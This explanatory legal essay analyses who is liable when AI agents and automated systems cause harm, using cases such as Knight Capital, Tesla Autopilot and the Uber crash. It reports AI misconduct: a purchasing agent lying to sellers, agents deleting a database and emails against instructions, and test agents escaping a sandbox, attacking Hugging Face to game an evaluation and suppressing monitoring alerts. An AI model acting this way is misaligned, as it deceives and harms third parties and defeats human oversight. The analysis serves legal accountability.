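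| Basis for the second seller's claim | What the manager's silence changes | Is the claim stronger than the first seller's was? |
|---|---|---|
| Actual authority to lie | The agent might infer that the firm tolerates the lie | Slightly, if the agent had a record that the manager read the report |
| Apparent authority | Nothing, because the second seller didn't know about the first order | No |
| Estoppel | The manager knew about conduct that could mislead other sellers | Perhaps, if the agent bought without revealing the firm |
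| Ratification | The manager has a specific reason to check how the agent got the second discount | Yes, if the firm keeps the new laptops without checking |
| The firm's own fraud | A person at the firm knew about the lie and let the next order proceed | Yes |
| Negligence | The firm had a warning before the second seller lost money | Yes |

The claim based on actual authority remains weak even if the software recorded that the manager had opened the report. Deceiving sellers could expose the firm to a lawsuit, so a reasonable agent would not normally take a week of silence as permission to do it. The claim would be much stronger if the manager had repeatedly approved discounts knowing that they came from the same lie.

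The fraud claim changes more because it doesn't require the software to be a legal agent. After the first order, the firm could say that none of its staff had known about the false statement when the agent made it. The manager now knows that the tool makes such statements and has let it contact another seller. US fraud law generally covers false statements made recklessly as well as knowingly. The manager could still answer that the lie looked like a single malfunction. That answer would be more believable if the manager had opened the report five minutes before the second order rather than a week before.

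Ratifying the first order does not ratify the second, because the firm must assent to each act. But the first report makes willful ignorance easier to prove. The first time, an unexplained discount of about 10 percent might not have required the manager to investigate. But when the same agent obtains the same discount a week later, the manager already knows how the agent might have obtained it.

The second order may also help the first seller. California's jury instruction lets jurors infer approval when a principal voluntarily keeps a benefit after learning of the unauthorized act. The firm could argue that a week was not long enough to investigate and decide what to do about the $5,500 discount. But it let the agent negotiate again without correcting it, which makes it harder to believe that the firm was still deciding.

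Regulation E is a useful comparison, although it does not apply to the firm. According to Wipfli's *Regulation E consumer liability*, a consumer has 60 days to report an unauthorized transfer after the bank sends a statement showing it. The consumer is liable for unauthorized transfers made after those 60 days if the bank proves that a timely report would have prevented them. A court could similarly hold the firm responsible for a second loss that the manager could have prevented, without treating silence as approval of the first.

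To avoid both problems, the manager would have had to correct the first lie and take steps to keep the agent from lying again. Telling the first seller the truth and offering to return the laptops would have been good evidence that the firm had not ratified the first lie. But if the manager then left the agent running unchanged, the second seller's fraud and negligence claims would be almost as strong, because they depend on what the manager knew before the second order.

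## Who pays when someone could have stopped the system but did not?

A manager who knows that an AI agent lied to one seller and still lets it order from another may be negligent, and so may the firm. To win a negligence claim, the second seller has to prove that someone owed it a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and so caused its loss. It doesn't have to prove that the software was a legal agent or that anyone ratified the software's actions.

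Often several people could have prevented the same harm, such as the employee watching the system, her employer and the company that designed it. Courts can then divide the loss among them.

### When a power to stop becomes a duty

US law generally doesn't require people to prevent harm they had no part in creating. A visitor who notices a warehouse robot heading toward a worker has no legal duty to press the emergency button, but the company that runs the robot does. Under § 39 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a person whose earlier conduct created a continuing risk of physical harm must take reasonable care to prevent or reduce that harm, even if that conduct was blameless.

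Courts have no special test for stop controls. Under the general rules, liability depends mostly on how much control the person had, whether harm was foreseeable, whether there was a warning, and whether there was time to act.

Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947) involved all four. A barge broke loose in New York Harbor, began to leak and sank. Its attendant had been away for 21 hours. If he had been aboard, he could have called nearby tugs to pump out the water, so Hand held that the barge's owner should bear part of the loss. He expressed the test as a formula, under which leaving out a precaution is negligent if

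B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm and L is the size of the loss.

The formula helps explain why a warning matters so much. Suppose that pausing the purchasing agent for a day would cost the firm $200, and that a lie would cost the next seller $2,200. Before anyone knows that the agent lies, the risk might look like 1 in 100, so the expected loss is $22 and the firm can reasonably leave the agent running. After the first lie, the risk might look like 1 in 5, which raises the expected loss to $440, and the firm should pause the agent. Juries seldom do this arithmetic, and nobody could estimate these probabilities precisely, but the same facts would influence a jury.

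Negligence also requires less knowledge than ratification. A manager who didn't recognize the danger can still be negligent if a reasonable person in the same position would have. An unread log might therefore help prove negligence even where it doesn't prove ratification, if a reasonable manager would have read it.

A person is not negligent for failing to use a control that doesn't work. Summer Yue, whose OpenClaw agent kept deleting her emails after she told it to stop, did what a reasonable person would have done at that point. A critic could fault only her earlier decision to connect the agent to her real inbox.

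When an agent acts too fast for people to stop it, the duty can likewise shift to taking precautions beforehand. PocketOS's coding agent deleted the company's live database in about nine seconds, too fast for most people to notice the problem, understand it and respond. If PocketOS was careless, it was before the deletion, for example in leaving a powerful access token where the agent could find it.

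Negligence law protects people and property better than it protects money. Under the economic loss rule, many US courts refuse to award damages for carelessness that causes only financial loss. The second laptop seller lost $2,200 on the price but suffered no physical damage, so a claim for fraud or negligent misrepresentation would probably be safer than an ordinary negligence claim. The rule would matter less if a robot had injured a worker.

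### Negligent supervision

Section 7.05 of the agency Restatement applies the duty of care to a principal that works through an agent. Suppose two customers tell a courier company that one of its drivers texts while driving. The company does nothing, and the driver hits a cyclist the following week. The cyclist can sue the company for negligent supervision, because it was warned and could have disciplined the driver or taken him off the road.

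A negligent supervision claim can succeed where vicarious liability fails. It covers independent contractors as well as employees, and it can cover an employee's acts outside the scope of employment. But the claimant must prove that the principal was careless and that better supervision would have prevented the harm.

If an AI agent is legally a tool, § 7.05 doesn't strictly apply, and the injured person would sue for negligent use of equipment. The evidence would be much the same, including earlier errors, complaints, and what the company did about them. The equipment claim might be easier to win, because many states allow a negligent supervision claim only if the employee committed a tort, and a program can't commit one.

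To supervise an AI agent reasonably, a firm should check its work more often when the agent can do serious damage, and should follow up on any problems the firm finds. The firm probably doesn't have to read every message the agent sends, just as an employer doesn't have to ride with every driver.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On August 1, 2012, the US brokerage Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because its staff did not stop a faulty trading system for about 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, set out the findings of its investigation in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

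Knight's order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A few days earlier, a technician had installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, which still held Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on. In 2005, Knight had moved the part of the program that signaled to Power Peg when an order was complete, and it never retested the result.

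So when 212 customer orders arrived with the reused setting, the eighth server kept sending new orders long after it had filled the originals. The system made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, about 1,500 a second.

Knight had a warning before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. From about 8:01, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails that referred to SMARS and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

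After the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But Knight had not connected that limit to the router, so exceeding it didn't stop any orders. The monitoring screen didn't display the limits or send automatic alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

The technology team tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made those servers run Power Peg too. The SEC found that Knight needed "clear guidance for its technology personnel as to when to disconnect" a faulty system.

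An earlier error makes the loss look more foreseeable. In October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks accidentally used test data to generate real price quotes, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't consider whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

Knight agreed to pay $12 million, less than 3% of what it had lost, without admitting or denying the findings. The case was the first enforcement action under the market access rule, according to the SEC (2013). The order concerned Knight's controls and did not decide whether Knight owed anything to other traders, some of whom had bought or sold at worse prices because of the faulty orders.

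The people operating the system could have disconnected the router, but Knight had given them no rule for when to do so and poor information about what was happening. The SEC brought its case against the firm rather than the technician who had missed a server, noting that a simple double-check could have caught his mistake. Knight had also designed the system, so the SEC did not have to separate a designer's fault from a user's. It would have to if a firm had rented an AI agent from a developer.

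### A driver and a carmaker

*Benavides v. Tesla* divided fault between a user and a designer. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot helps with steering and speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone, bent down to look for it and drove through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. The car hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

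Benavides Leon's estate and Angulo sued Tesla. They argued that the car was defective because Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads like that one, did too little to make them pay attention, and had not designed the car to brake for obstacles outside its lane. They also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate.

Tesla (2025) blamed McGee alone. He had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control, and he admitted that he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention. Tesla also argued that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash.

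In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. McGee was not a defendant because he had already settled with the plaintiffs (Marquette University Law School, *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, 2025). The jury valued the harm at $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025). Tesla's share was 33% of the combined $129 million, or about $42.6 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which brought Tesla's total to about $243 million.

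Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. She wrote that the trial evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) still listed the case as pending there in August 2026.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports Tesla. Its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that a reasonably safe product doesn't become unsafe because a reckless person misuses it. It adds that a car that brakes for obstacles outside its lane may also brake for things that aren't there and be hit from behind. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court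 to reverse the judgment. If it won't, they want it to cut the punitive damages to about $128 million, three times the compensatory damages.

The jury held the driver mainly responsible, but didn't accept his carelessness as a complete defense for Tesla. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have expected drivers to stop paying attention and designed the car accordingly. A claimant could make a similar argument about an AI agent whose users approve nearly every prompt without reading it.

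The verdict is limited evidence of what other juries would do. An earlier jury found Tesla not responsible at all for a fatal Autopilot crash in which the driver had been drinking, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. *Benavides* was the first such case in which the victim was outside the car. Jurors may have more sympathy for a bystander, who never chose to rely on Autopilot.

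### How courts divide the loss

Tesla owes only its own share of the compensatory damages because Florida generally uses several liability, under which each defendant pays in proportion to its fault. The plaintiffs can't collect McGee's 67% share, about $86 million, from Tesla, no matter how little McGee paid them in the settlement.

Other states still use joint and several liability in at least some cases. In those cases, a claimant can collect the full damages from one defendant, who then has to recover the other defendants' shares from them.

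The difference matters most when one defendant cannot pay. Suppose an AI agent deletes a customer's files, causing $100,000 in damage. A jury finds the company that ran the agent 50% at fault, a software vendor 30%, and the customer 20% for not keeping backups. The vendor is bankrupt and uninsured.

| | Share of fault | Several liability | Joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company pays | 50% | $50,000 | $80,000 |
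| Vendor pays | 30% | $0 | $0 |
| Customer bears | 20% | $50,000 | $20,000 |

A jury probably couldn't assign any percentage of fault to the AI agent, since it is not a person and can't legally be at fault. A juror who thinks the software was to blame would still have to decide which person or company should have prevented the error. This helps the customer in a state with several liability, because nobody would pay a share assigned to the software.

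An employer usually pays for an employee's share of the liability. If an engineer carelessly ignores an alert while doing her job, her employer is vicariously liable for her negligence, whatever the legal status of the software she was monitoring. A company therefore gains little in a civil case by arguing that one of its own employees should have stopped the system.

### The Uber test car

Criminal law does not divide fault by percentage. On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel as the safety driver, responsible for taking over if the system failed.

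Prosecutors announced in 2019 that they found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. In 2020 they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She was accused of being distracted by her phone, which she denied, according to DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* (2020). Billeaud and Snow report in *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* that she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment on July 28, 2023, and was sentenced to three years of supervised probation. Under the plea agreement, the crime would become a misdemeanor if she completed probation, according to KTNV's *Backup driver in self driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*.

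The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, concluded that the main cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road. It thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

The NTSB also criticized Uber. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash, but the software didn't correctly predict her path, partly because Uber had not designed it to expect pedestrians outside crosswalks. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's system was driving. To avoid false alarms, it had also programmed a one-second delay before the system responded to an emergency. The first audible alert came about 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had recently cut the number of safety drivers in each car from two to one. The NTSB found that Uber supervised them poorly and did too little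 about automation complacency, the loss of attention that sets in when a machine usually works.

Vasquez could have braked at any time, so her conviction punished her for failing to do something she was able to do. But Uber had made the job harder to do well, and only she faced charges. To convict Uber, prosecutors would have had to prove a crime beyond a reasonable doubt, which is harder than proving negligence in a civil case. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks, so no civil jury decided how to divide the fault.

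### Rules that require someone to stop

Negligence law decides afterwards whether someone should have stopped a system. Some regulators impose the duty in advance.

The EU AI Act, as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them. High-risk systems include those that employers use to screen job applicants and lenders use to assess people's credit (Annex III), and those that serve a safety function in products such as medical devices (Annex I). Where appropriate, the overseer must be able to override the system's output and interrupt the system with "a ‘stop’ button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a safe halt. The overseer must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces.

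The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, to monitor the system, and to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If a deployer has "reason to consider" that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. This duty applies as soon as the deployer has reason to suspect a danger, so a deployer can't avoid it by failing to investigate.

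Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the start date from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for Annex III systems, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 for Annex I systems. The Act generally doesn't cover high-risk systems already on the market on those dates unless their design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until August 2, 2030 to comply.

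The laptop firm's purchasing agent probably isn't high-risk, so these duties wouldn't cover it. Where they do apply, a deployer that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. The Act leaves compensation for injured people mostly to other laws.

Financial regulators have gone further because automated trading can cause large losses before anyone reacts. The US market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, requires brokers to have controls reasonably designed to block mistaken orders, duplicate orders and orders above preset financial limits. The rule doesn't specifically require a stop button, but the SEC criticized Knight for having no procedure to halt SMARS when it behaved abnormally. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* lists controls that halt such a system among the lessons for other brokers.

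EU law is more explicit. Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires investment firms that use trading algorithms to have "kill functionality", the ability to cancel all their unexecuted orders immediately in an emergency. Compliance staff must be able to use it themselves or directly contact someone who can. Monitoring systems must send alerts within five seconds of the relevant event. At Knight, the first emails arrived almost an hour and a half before trading began, but nobody acted on them.

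Exchanges can halt trading too. During most of the trading day, US stock markets pause for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7%, and again if the fall reaches 13%. If it reaches 20% at any time, they close for the day. These halts respond to prices across the whole market, so they might not stop one broker's faulty program.

The trading rules combine human monitoring with automatic limits that work even if nobody is paying attention, while Article 14 of the AI Act mostly requires that a person be able to intervene. One of the Act's recitals, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, also calls for built-in constraints that the system cannot override. Automatic limits are more likely to work than human intervention for an AI agent that can do serious damage in nine seconds.

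In US courts, breaking a safety rule can count as negligence in itself if the rule was meant to prevent the kind of accident that happened. Following the rule is evidence of reasonable care but doesn't rule out negligence. A company could have a working stop button and still be negligent because nobody used it.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that putting a person in charge of an automated system can make that person a scapegoat. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares such people to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the passengers. When a complex system fails, the nearest human operator takes the blame, even if they had little control, and this protects the technology and the company behind it.

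One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Official accounts put much of the blame on the operators, who had misunderstood what was happening. But a light on the control panel had misled them. It showed only that a valve had received the signal to close, and the valve was stuck open. Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude, lost control.

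The argument also applies to AI agents. A company could assign one employee to approve hundreds of actions a day, knowing that nobody can read them all carefully, and then blame her for the one that went wrong. In Anthropic's study of permission prompts, most testers failed when it mattered. If a company relies mainly on such approvals for protection, most of its reviewers will probably fail too, and each failure will look like an individual's mistake.

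Defenders of human oversight can reply that negligence law already takes limited control into account. The standard is what a reasonable person could have done with the information, time and authority the overseer had, so someone who could not have stopped the system was not negligent. An overseer who could have stopped it should not escape responsibility just because the designer was careless too, and *Benavides* shows that a jury can blame both. Article 26 also requires deployers to give overseers real authority. And if overseers faced no consequences, they might be even less attentive.

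This reply works fairly well for civil claims, where the employer usually pays for the overseer's mistake. It is weaker in criminal cases, where no jury divides the fault and prosecutors may find it easier to prove one person's lapse than a company's poor decisions. It also doesn't help a user with no employer to pay for them, as McGee's 67% share illustrates.

It is also doubtful that blame makes people more careful in long, repetitive monitoring jobs. Vasquez knew that a crash could kill someone, which should have been a stronger reason to watch the road than any lawsuit. If attention fades because the machine is usually right, a company will prevent more harm by sending fewer and clearer alerts, or by limiting what the machine can do, than by threatening the person who watches it.

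Elish's objection is therefore more about who should bear the duty to stop the system than about whether that duty should exist. A reviewer who has ten minutes to check one unusual $53,000 order can fairly be held responsible for approving it. But when a reviewer gets a vague prompt every few seconds, the company that set up the job should be held responsible instead.

Some harm will happen even when everyone takes reasonable care. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if careful use of AI agents cannot eliminate the risk to third parties. If nobody was careless, a negligence claim fails and the injured person bears the loss, unless they can sue on a ground that doesn't require fault.

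## When can the developer be made to pay?

A developer is most exposed to liability when it runs the AI agent itself, because it is then the principal as well as the maker. When a customer runs the agent, the developer can blame the customer's instructions or the access the customer gave the agent. If the customer sues, the developer can also rely on their contract.

US law has four main grounds for a claim against a developer, and none requires a court to treat the software as a legal agent.

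| Ground | What the claimant must prove | The developer's strongest defense |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer owed a duty of care, fell short of it and caused the loss | The loss was purely financial, or reasonable care would not have prevented it |
| Product defect | The developer supplied a defective product, and the defect caused injury or property damage | The software was not a product, or no safer design was practical |
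| Abnormally dangerous activity | The activity was uncommon and carried a high risk of physical harm even with reasonable care | Reasonable care would have controlled the risk |
| Contract | The developer broke a promise to the claimant | The contract disclaims the promise or caps the damages |

### When a customer's agent harms an outsider

In an example from Brinsa, an employee asks an AI agent to deal with a customer's complaint but wants only a draft reply. The employer has connected the agent to its customer records and outgoing email, and the application's developer has set the agent to send replies without asking. If the agent emails someone's private information, the employer and the developer have both contributed to the leak.

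The person whose information leaked could sue the employer for giving the agent too much access, and the developer for letting it send email without being asked. A jury could divide the fault between them, as the jury in *Benavides* did between the driver and Tesla. If a separate company built the underlying AI model, it would be harder to sue successfully, because it didn't decide which records the agent could access or when it could send email. The claimant would need evidence about the model itself, such as tests in which it often ignored instructions to write only a draft.

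A disclaimer in the developer's terms is no defense against an outsider who never accepted them. California has also let bystanders bring product liability claims since *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), in which a car with an alleged defect crossed the road and hit another car.

Product liability is "strict", so the claimant has to prove a defect but not carelessness. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a design is defective in California if the product is less safe than an ordinary user would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. On the second test, once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to justify the design. The developer of the email agent would have to explain why the software sent messages without confirmation. The developer could reply that a confirmation screen would have changed nothing, and cite Anthropic's finding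 that users of its coding agent approve nearly every permission prompt.

Courts have not settled whether software is a product. The Restatement on product liability defines products as tangible items, and includes other things if people distribute and use them similarly enough. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let claims about a chatbot app's design proceed, but distinguished them from claims about the ideas it expressed. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges defective design and failure to warn, and ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* lists strict liability among Florida's claims over ChatGPT. Even if these suits succeed, product liability mainly covers injury to people and damage to their property, so it fits a case where a warehouse robot hits a worker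 much better than one where an agent leaks an email.

### When the agent harms the company that runs it

The car rental software company PocketOS lost its live database in April 2026 when its coding agent, Cursor, deleted it. PocketOS could blame at least three other companies: the maker of Cursor, the cloud provider that hosted the data, and Anthropic, whose Claude Opus 4.6 model the agent was running.

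PocketOS's best design argument might be against the cloud provider, which could have required a second step before deleting a storage volume. It could also argue that Cursor should have asked a person to confirm any destructive command. The claim against Anthropic looks weaker, because a model that can act through many tools cannot easily detect which ones lack safeguards. PocketOS could answer that the model broke explicit safety rules it had received.

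After the deletion, the agent wrote a "confession" that listed the principles it had violated. This might help show that the rules were in its instructions. It would not be an admission by Anthropic or Cursor's maker, and a model's explanation of its own behavior can be wrong.

All three companies could reply that PocketOS had left a powerful access token where the agent could find it. In most states, this would reduce an award but not necessarily defeat the claim. The economic loss rule is a bigger obstacle, because a court could treat the lost data as a purely financial loss. PocketOS could argue that the database was damaged property, but a federal appeals court held in *America Online v. St. Paul Mercury* (2003), an insurance case, that computer data and software were not tangible property.

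### Vendor terms and indemnities

A company in PocketOS's position would therefore depend heavily on its contracts. Software vendors commonly disclaim any promise that their products are free of errors, and cap their liability at what the customer paid over the previous twelve months. For a customer paying $200 a month, the cap is $2,400, even if the failure costs the customer $300,000. US courts usually enforce such terms between businesses.

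A vendor can also state in the contract that the customer is responsible for everything the AI agent does. That clause is fairly persuasive when the customer gave a careless instruction, but less so when the vendor's spending cap failed, especially if the vendor had advertised the cap as a safeguard. A court might then find that the clause conflicts with the contract's terms on the cap, and courts often interpret unclear terms against the party that wrote them.

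Under California Civil Code § 1668, courts will not enforce contract terms that exempt a party from responsibility for its own fraud or willful injury. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the California Supreme Court applied this rule to caps on damages as well as complete exemptions. The ruling would help a customer who could prove that the vendor deliberately harmed it, but proving only that the software had a bug would not be enough.

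An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses. Suppose an outsider wins $100,000 from a developer over something a customer's agent did. If the customer agreed to indemnify the developer, the developer can try to recover the money from the customer. The outsider can still collect from the developer, so the developer bears the loss if the customer is bankrupt. Courts generally want clear wording before they make a customer pay for the developer's own negligence. Some AI vendors promise to indemnify their business customers, but mainly against copyright claims. Such a promise would not help a company whose agent deleted a database.

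### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

European Union law does not let a manufacturer avoid product liability through its contract terms. The revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, covers products marketed from December 9, 2026. It expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems and software that runs as an online service, but excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

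The claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, a court must consider the product's ability to keep learning after release. To make proof easier, the directive requires a court to presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to. The court can also presume a defect or the causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

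The developer's best defense may be that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the developer controlled the product. Member states can restrict this defense. It would not help much with a failure that the developer's own tests had revealed, and it seems unlikely to cover a well-known problem such as models ignoring instructions. The developer could instead argue that people are not entitled to expect an AI agent to follow instructions perfectly.

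Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive. It covers death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, property damage and the loss of data, except data used for professional purposes. Someone whose AI agent deletes their family photos could have a claim, but PocketOS would not, and neither would someone whose shopping agent overpaid. The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025. Businesses therefore still have to rely on their contracts and each country's tort law.

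### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI was both the developer and the principal in a July 2026 incident. It was testing how well experimental models could hack, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. The agents got out and attacked Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged in an August 26 report that the models had bypassed its controls and compromised Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

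The AI evaluator METR published an independent report the same day. It found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes METR's findings that some agents called their conduct "out of scope and unethical" in their reasoning and that the agents did not try to notify humans.

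Hugging Face's investigation indicated that the agents were trying to get answers to a test. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications.

OpenAI had chosen the models, built the test environment and started the evaluations itself, so it had no customer to blame. Product liability still fits poorly, because OpenAI was experimenting with the models and had not sold them to anyone. Hugging Face would have a stronger claim in negligence, at least on whether OpenAI took reasonable care.

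Hugging Face, like PocketOS, would have difficulty recovering because of the kind of loss it suffered. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court held that businesses near a huge gas leak could not recover lost income in negligence without injury or property damage. Hugging Face's main costs were probably for investigating and repairing its systems, and OpenAI could argue that these are also purely financial losses. California's computer crime law lets a computer's owner recover such costs, but only from someone who acted knowingly.

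### California v. OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two state laws. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law lets the state ask a court to end a condition that interferes with rights shared by the whole community. Under these laws, California can sue without proving that anyone at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face.

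No court has decided whether the state's allegations are true. The main ones are:

- OpenAI knew its models could carry out cyberattacks and behave unpredictably, but deliberately removed safeguards when it tested them.
- In the weeks before the attack, it "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped.
- It failed to follow its own internal policies, while assuring the public that it tested its models under strict control.
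- It refused to give investigators detailed information about all the incidents it knew of.

The state also points out that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

California demanded information from OpenAI in late September (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI allegedly told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

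California is seeking court orders that would make OpenAI stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. It is also seeking restitution, any profits from the violations, and a civil penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalties for the two defendants would total $400,000. The total could be far higher if the court counted each misleading statement to a consumer. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per violation. Penalties go to the government, so Hugging Face would still have to bring its own claim for its losses.

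In a press statement, OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said that California's suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem "identified by every major AI lab" (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards, and a framework for identifying when agents depart from the company's instructions (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

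Other companies' practices are relevant to whether OpenAI acted reasonably, but not decisive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held tugboat owners liable for not equipping their tugs with working radios that could have received storm warnings, even though most tugs had none. He reasoned that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. According to Johnson, METR told Congress that many leading AI companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on prompts to restrain them. A court could decide that these safeguards were inadequate even though they were common.

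Four days before California sued, several nonprofits brought claims under the Unfair Competition Law against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists other incidents, including one in which an AI agent submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police. The complaint argues, as OpenAI does, that the problem is widespread, but treats this as a reason to sue all five companies.

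The nuisance claim may be the harder one for California to win. A California appeals court accepted a similar theory in *People v. ConAgra* (2017), against companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes. But Oklahoma's Supreme Court rejected a similar theory in 2021 when it overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids. OpenAI could argue that a break-in at one company does not interfere with a public right, and that OpenAI has since fixed the cause. The state replies that every computer connected to the internet remains at risk, and cites OpenAI's later disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts.

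### Why hacking law fits poorly

The federal hacking statute requires intentional access, and no human appears to have decided to break into Hugging Face. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) describes a consensus that, partly for this reason, OpenAI probably did not violate the statute.

The obvious counterexample is Robert Morris, a graduate student who released a self-copying program in 1988 that disrupted much of the early internet. He had not meant to cause so much damage, but in *United States v. Morris* (1991) a federal appeals court upheld his conviction. The government had to prove that he intended to access the computers without authorization, not that he intended the damage. Morris had written his program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI had set its agents a test inside what it thought was a closed environment.

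A court could not easily solve this by looking for intent in the agents' written reasoning. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached outside systems during tests. According to Techdirt, some prompts had described everything around the models as simulated, but a configuration error had made this untrue. If a developer's guilt depended on its model's reasoning, Anthropic might be innocent because it had misinformed its models, while OpenAI might be guilty because some of its agents had recognized that the attack was wrong.

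California's computer crime law is somewhat broader. It covers anyone who "knowingly" and without permission accesses a computer or causes someone else's computer to be accessed, which better describes a company that starts a test and loses control of it. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI under this law on September 29. LASST wants an injunction and no damages. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, said it sued because Hugging Face, "the obvious potential plaintiff", had not. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

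LASST also cites AB 316, which prevents OpenAI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. But LASST must still prove that OpenAI acted knowingly, which requires evidence of what people at the company knew. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports LASST's allegation that they knew hundreds of agents were out of control.

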